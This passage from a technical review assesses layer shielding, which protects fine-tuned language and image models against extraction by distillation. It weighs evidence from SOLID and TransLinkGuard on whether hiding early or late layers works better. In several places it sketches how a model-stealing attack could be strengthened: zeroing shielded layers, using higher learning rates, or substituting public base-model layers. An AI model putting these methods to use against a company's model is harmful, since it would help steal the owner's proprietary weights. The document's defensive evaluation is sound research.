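Training adapters only in the highest-scoring half of the layers reduced DeBERTa-v3's average on eight language tasks from 88.50 to 88.23. RoBERTa's average fell by up to 2.5 points. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B improved on most of the mathematics and coding tests, while Gemma-7B did slightly worse.

A company that hides all its adapters could use this method to move data in and out of the TEE less often. AegisGuard does this by exposing some trained adapters, whereas the layers this method leaves untouched contain no private weights. Ogawa's team didn't test shielding, so the time saved hasn't been measured.

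Kowsher, Polat and colleagues (2025), in *SliceFine*, argue that it hardly matters which weights are fine-tuned. They train narrow groups of rows or columns in the existing weight matrices and freeze everything else, moving to a different group every few hundred steps. This matched other efficient fine-tuning methods on language and vision tasks. They reason that a pretrained model already has most of the features a new task needs, and that any wide enough group of weights can adjust how the model uses them, though unfamiliar tasks need wider groups.

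If that is right, where ordinary fine-tuning changes a model is partly an accident of which weights it was free to change, and many other changes might have worked as well. Research on reinforcement learning is consistent with this. Li and Sen's team cite a 2025 paper by Mukherjee and colleagues, *Reinforcement learning finetunes small subnetworks in large language models*, as showing that changing only a sparse set of weights can match a full update. A sparse change may still be awkward to shield, because a small share of the weights could be spread over every layer.

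### What each measurement would advise

None of the experiments in this section tried to steal a model. Their advice about shielding is therefore indirect, and it often conflicts.

| Measurement | Layers it would tell a company to hide | Why the advice could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Change in activations | Usually the last few | They may only have inherited earlier changes |
| Change in weights | Those that moved furthest | The movement may not affect the answers |
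| Importance when inputs are corrupted | The few that the task relies on | The public model may have the same ones |
| Deletion | Those the model can't work without | A public version may work as well |
| Swapping in public weights | Those whose public versions do most damage | An attacker may be able to retrain them |
| Relearning from random weights | Those that need most data | An attacker may have a public version |

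For a model fine-tuned from a public base, the best place to start is replacing its layers with the base model's, both one at a time and in groups, because an attacker already has the base model's layers. The company should test the modified model on its own task, including the long or difficult cases that customers care about.

If a swap does a lot of damage, a simulated attack can show how much of that damage retraining would repair. For a model that writes text, the attack should retrain on whole passages instead of single labels.

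## SOLID and the case for shielding a language model's first layers

*A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that hiding a single early layer of a language model can protect it about as well as hiding every layer. When they hid a single late layer instead, the attacker recovered most of the model's abilities. These results contradict the usual advice to hide late layers first. But their attacker replaced the hidden layers with random weights, whereas the attackers of fine-tuned image networks used weights from a public model.

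Their system, SOLID, is for a company that installs its language model on the premises of a customer who wants to fine-tune it without sending data off site. The company hides the first few layers in secure hardware and leaves the others open for the customer to train. An earlier version of the work, *Enhancing the Resilience of LLMs Against Grey-box Extractions*, calls the method EX-Priv, and another, *Archilles’ Heel in Semi-open LLMs* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024), calls it SCARA. All three versions report the same central finding, so they count as one piece of evidence.

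### The attack and the distillation ratio

The attack follows the same steps as the one on image networks, except that the attacker gives the shielded layers random weights instead of public ones. The attacker then trains the whole model, including the copied layers, on examples of the victim's answers.

The smallest training set had 51,000 examples. Half came from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and responses, and half from extra training questions for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Larger sets, of up to 500,000 examples, also included conversations and mathematics problems. Even the smallest set is about a hundred times the query limit that Zhang and colleagues allowed on CIFAR-10.

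Huang's team measure success by the distillation ratio:

R = copy's score / victim's score

If the victim scores 40% on a test and the copy scores 30%, the ratio is 75%. The team averaged the ratios over 16 benchmarks covering reasoning, reading, knowledge, coding and mathematics.

| Victim | First layers hidden | Last layers hidden | Everything hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, 1 of 32 layers | 25.3% | 86.5% | 25.9% |
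| Mistral-7B, 1 of 32 layers | 22.5% | 73.7% | 22.8% |
| Llama2-70B, 2 of 80 layers | 21.7% | 74.9% | 22.6% |
| Phi-2, 2 of 32 layers | 23.9% | 88.9% | 22.4% |

For Phi-2, the paper's main table lists only one late layer as hidden, but its scores match the appendix results for hiding the last two layers.

A ratio of 25% represents almost none of the model's ability, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice tests. Winogrande, a test of common sense, has two options per question. The copy of Llama2-7B with its first layer hidden got 51.0% on it, about what random guessing would score, but that is 77% of the victim's 66.4%. On MMLU, which has four options, the copy's 24.3% gives a ratio of 53%. On the mathematics and coding tests, where guessing doesn't help, the copy scored zero.

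If we treat the 25.9% for a fully hidden Llama2-7B as the floor, the attacker who lacked only the last layer recovered about 82% of what could be recovered above it, while the attacker who lacked only the first layer recovered none.

Hiding late layers did lower the copy's scores on harder tests. With the last two layers of Llama2-70B hidden, the copy scored 27.75% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with the victim's 53.15%. On MMLU it matched the victim, and the copy of Llama2-7B with the last layer hidden scored 110% of its victim's result. The attacker had trained on MMLU questions, which probably explains these results, so a high score relative to the victim's on that test is weak evidence of theft.

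More training data helped the attacker who lacked the last layer much more than the one who lacked the first. When the training set for Llama2-7B grew from 51,000 to 500,000 examples, the average ratio rose from 86.5% to 96.9% with the last layer hidden, and from 25.3% to 25.8% with the first layer hidden.

A company can protect a language model by hiding its late layers if it hides enough of them. In another comparison, the team left the first six layers of Llama2-7B exposed, hid the other 26 and added noise to the outputs, which lowered the ratio to 24.4%. Hiding only the end of the model is also weak because an attacker can partly infer the final projection (the matrix that turns the last vector into a score for each token) from the model's outputs. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) tries to block this attack.

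Hiding 26 layers would also defeat SOLID's other purpose, letting customers fine-tune the model. After fine-tuning for mathematics, Llama2-7B scored 29.34% on GSM8K with every layer open, 28.96% with the first layer hidden and 21.76% with the first five hidden. Hiding the last layers instead of the first made little difference to fine-tuning. Llama2-70B scored 62.40% with its first two layers hidden and 62.53% with its last two hidden.

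### Where the protection falls away

Huang's team hid one layer at a time, at different depths, and repeated the attack to find out how far the protection extends. The table gives results for Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, whose layers the paper numbers from 0 to 31. Each figure is the copy's average score divided by the victim's, so the floor is a little higher than in the previous table.

| Hidden layer | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B |
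|---|---|---|
| Any tested layer from 0 to 14 | 29.6–31.9% | 26.2–28.2% |
| 16 | 36.9% | 28.8% |
| 20 | 51.0% | 29.8% |
| 24 | 68.9% | 42.1% |
| 28 | 80.3% | 48.6% |
| 30 | 86.2% | 64.1% |
| All layers | 31.4% | 26.1% |

In Llama2-7B, hiding any one of the tested layers up to about layer 14 protected the model as well as hiding all of it. In Mistral-7B, which has the same number of layers, this held up to about layer 24. In either model, hiding layer 10 would have worked about as well as hiding the first layer.

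In Phi-2, by contrast, hiding the first two layers gave a ratio of 29.2%, close to the 25.6% for hiding everything, but hiding the next two gave 55.9%. Phi-1.5, a smaller model from the same family, showed the same jump after its first two layers. A company that hid layers 2 and 3 of such a model because early layers had worked for Llama would lose much of the protection.

The rule fails altogether in OPT-350M, the smallest model tested. The victim model scores so low that hiding everything still leaves a ratio of 61.1%. Hiding the first two of its 24 layers gave 88.8% and hiding the last two gave 85.4%, so hiding the last two protected the model slightly better. The best pairs were in the middle, at about 81%, still far above the 61.1% from hiding everything.

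The team also tried hiding only part of the first layer of Llama2-7B. Hiding one attention matrix, about 0.25% of the model's weights, gave a ratio of 84.9%. Hiding all four attention matrices gave 56.3%, and hiding the whole layer, about 3% of the weights, gave 29.5%. For Mistral-7B, about half a layer was enough.

### The transition-layer theorem

Huang's team explain the pattern with a theorem about an infinitely deep network. Under this theorem, if the attacker's replacement for one early layer is wrong, the final output almost always collapses to rank one, which here means that every token ends up with the same vector. Beyond a certain depth, which the team call the transition layer, a wrong replacement does not necessarily have this effect.

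The collapse comes from attention, which averages the tokens' vectors. Each layer in the theorem computes

Y = X + AX

where X has one row per token and each row of A holds attention weights that add up to 1. The values of any one feature consist of a shared part, which is the same for every token, and the differences between tokens. Averaging leaves the shared part unchanged, so adding the average to the input doubles it. Averaging reduces the differences, so they grow by a smaller factor, at most 1 + β, where β is between 0 and 1.

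Suppose the intact network has no shared part, and a wrong layer creates one at a fraction α of the way through L layers. The shared part doubles in each of the (1 − α)L layers that remain, while the differences grow by at most (1 + β) in each of the L layers. In a deep enough network, the shared part overwhelms the differences if

2^(1 − α) > 1 + β

or, rearranged,

α < log₂(2 / (1 + β))

With β = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.415, so an error in roughly the first 41.5% of the layers would ruin the output. A later error would pass through too few layers to grow that large.

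The theorem describes a much simplified transformer, whose layers have no feed-forward part and whose attention has no value or output matrices. It also assumes that the attacker gets one layer wrong and has perfect copies of all the others, whereas the attack in the experiments retrains every layer.

The proof also has a gap. According to one of its lemmas, every layer exactly doubles the shared part, whatever the layer's weights. If so, a wrong layer can't create a shared part where there was none, and if the input already had one, the intact network would collapse too. Either way, the depth of the hidden layer wouldn't matter. The lemma holds when attention is symmetric, with any two tokens attending equally to each other, but in a model like Llama each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

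The theorem is therefore more useful as an intuition about how early errors grow than as a guarantee. The evidence for a transition layer comes from the experiments, where its position is different in each model family.

### Choosing layers without running the attack

SOLID uses a score called distillation difficulty, which requires no training, to decide how many of the first layers to hide. The company replaces the candidate layers with random weights, as the attacker would, and measures the model's average error on about 1,500 examples. It then looks for the smallest number of first layers whose replacement raises the error about as high as replacing every layer does.

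For Llama2-7B, the error was 11.1 with only layer 0 randomised, 3.1 with only layer 30 randomised and 11.2 with every layer randomised. Randomising layer 0 therefore made the model's predictions slightly worse than choosing uniformly among its 32,000 possible tokens, which would give an error of about 10.4 (the natural logarithm of 32,000).

Across hidden layers at different depths, the correlation between this score and the distillation ratio was between −0.92 and −0.98 in four models. In OPT-350M it was only −0.33, so the score couldn't identify the best layers there.

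Although the score correlates strongly with the attacker's ratio, choosing layers by score alone can still lead to serious mistakes. In Mistral-7B, layers 6 and 26 had similar scores (10.7 and 10.3), but the attacker's ratio was 26.3% for layer 6 and 49.6% for layer 26. A company could use the score to narrow the choice, then run the full attack on the few sets of layers that remain.

Distillation difficulty needs no training, which is attractive for a model with billions of weights. But it is essentially a test that resets layers to random weights, so it would give a high score to an important layer even if anyone could download that layer. An owner whose model has a public base could easily correct this by using the public layers' weights instead of random ones before measuring the error.

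### Whether a better attack would succeed

With the first layer hidden, the attacker's copy of Llama2-7B scored zero on mathematics and coding even after training on 500,000 examples. The first layer may be that hard to relearn, or the training may have failed, in which case a more careful attacker could do much better.

Random weights are a poor starting point for a transformer layer because they add noise to its input. An attacker could instead set the shielded layer's output matrices to zero, so that it adds nothing at first, and then train it. If layer 10 of Llama2-7B is as dispensable as most of the layers that Grant and colleagues zeroed in SmolVLA, the model might work even before this training. This is an inference, and zeroing is less likely to help with layer 0 because first layers are often critical.

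The training settings may also have favoured the defender. The attack on Llama2-7B used 51,000 examples and ran for only about 2,000 steps, at a learning rate of 0.00002. That rate is common for adjusting a trained model but low for a layer that starts from random weights. An attacker could train the new layer at a higher rate and the copied ones at a lower rate.

A different attack by the same team is harder to dismiss. A customer who fine-tunes the exposed layers needs to read the hidden layers' output, so the team collected that output and trained a substitute to reproduce it directly. The substitute trained for 30 passes at a learning rate of 0.00015, but the copies of Llama2-7B and Llama2-70B reached only 25.0% and 22.4%.

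This failure is surprising given how much information the outputs contain. Layer 0 of Llama2-7B produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token, so an attacker who records 51,000 texts of 100 tokens each has about 21 billion numbers to fit roughly 200 million weights. That should be more than enough, so the obstacle is more likely to be the training method than a lack of information. The claim that hiding the first layer is as safe as hiding the whole model needs testing by people trying to break it.

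The fully hidden baseline is also weak, because its attacker trains an entire language model from random weights on 51,000 examples, which has almost no chance of working. A real attacker would download another company's language model and train it on the victim's answers. This would raise the baseline for every shielding scheme, and the attacker might then have little reason to use the exposed layers.

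Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, recommend stating how many queries an attacker can make, how much data they have and how they can access the model. They studied defences that alter a model's outputs and found that one looked effective or ineffective depending on these assumptions. For layer shielding, researchers also need to state which public weights the attacker can use.

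### A comparison that doesn't show the same advantage

The closest independent comparison comes from Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *TransLinkGuard*. They attacked five transformers fine-tuned for particular tasks, using about 1% of each task's training data. One defence hid the first transformer layer, and the other hid the last transformer layer and everything after it, including the final projection.

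Hiding the first layer protected the model better than hiding the end in 10 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and worse in the other 10. On average, the copy's accuracy was 1.81 times the fully hidden baseline with the first layer hidden, and 1.73 times with the end hidden.

For LLaMA2-7B, hiding the end did better on three of the four tasks:

| Task | Nothing hidden | First layer hidden | Last layer and projection hidden |
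|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 42.68% | 15.92% | 3.15% |
| Database queries (Spider) | 35.81% | 8.91% | 5.83% |
| Medical questions (PubMedQA) | 71.00% | 13.50% | 17.00% |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 68.34% | 45.01% | 26.34% |

Part of the disagreement with SOLID may arise because Huang's team hid only the last transformer layer and left the final projection exposed. In LLaMA2-7B, the projection has about 131 million weights, so an attacker without it has far more to relearn.

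The projection can't explain why the attack succeeded so often when the first layer was hidden. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, which would give this attacker about 75. With those, the copy scored 15.92%, more than a third of the victim's score. Huang's attacker had 51,000 examples, none from a dedicated mathematics set, and scored zero on the same test.

Seventy-five problems seem far too few to train a random layer with 200 million weights. Starting from the public LLaMA2-7B's first layer instead would explain the result, but TransLinkGuard describes only copying the exposed weights and doesn't mention public ones. The attacks also had different targets, and a model fine-tuned for one task may be easier to repair for that task than a general model is for 16 benchmarks.

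### What changes when the attacker has a public base

If a company fine-tuned its model from a public one, an attacker can fill the gap with the public model's layers, which are much better than random weights. When Zhang and colleagues attacked VGG16, public early layers filled the gap almost perfectly. If language models behave the same way, SOLID's advantage could disappear for companies that start from a public model, as most do. This is an inference, because neither SOLID's experiments nor the TransLinkGuard comparison reports a test with public weights in the gap.

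Huang's team could have run that test on their own victim models. The two Llama 2 models they attacked were the chat versions, which Meta had fine-tuned from base models it also published. An attacker could replace the shielded layer 0 of Llama-2-7B-Chat with layer 0 from the public Llama-2-7B, without training anything.

Earlier experiments give mixed hints about how well shielding the first layers would work. Early layers' activations usually stay close to the pretrained model's after fine-tuning, but the two layer-swapping experiments disagreed about which layers do the most harm when replaced with the public ones. An attacker would also retrain the model after the swap, which neither experiment did.

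The protection that SOLID measured may therefore come from co-adaptation, the dependence between layers trained together, rather than from anything company-specific in the first layer. An attacker who lacks only the last layer has to learn just the final step, because every earlier layer still receives the input it was trained on. If the first layer is missing instead, the other 31 layers receive vectors unlike any they received in training. A different first layer might be just as good and still fail, because the layers above it were trained on the original's output.

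Fine-tuning removed this kind of loss in the 2014 ImageNet experiment, where the copied layers were already trained. That result does not necessarily contradict the explanation, because SOLID's attacker had to train a new first layer through 31 layers that had not been trained with it.

To tell the two explanations apart, a company could replace the shielded layer with random weights, the public base's first layer, or the first layer of a separately trained model, attached with small linear stitching layers. Each version would get the same training. If the public layer works and random weights don't, the shielded layer is important but not specific to the company's model. If even the separately trained layer works, co-adaptation was the main obstacle, and an attacker can overcome it without a public base.

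SOLID's results apply most directly to a company that trained its own model and has never released a related one. *CoreGuard* gives BloombergGPT, for finance, and Med-PaLM 2, for medicine, as examples of models with few comparable open alternatives. With no matching layers to download, an attacker would have to relearn the first layers or adapt them from an unrelated model. Tamkin and colleagues' experiments with BERT suggest that early layers are the hardest to relearn from random weights when the attacker has plenty of data. This protection ends once any close relative of the model becomes public.
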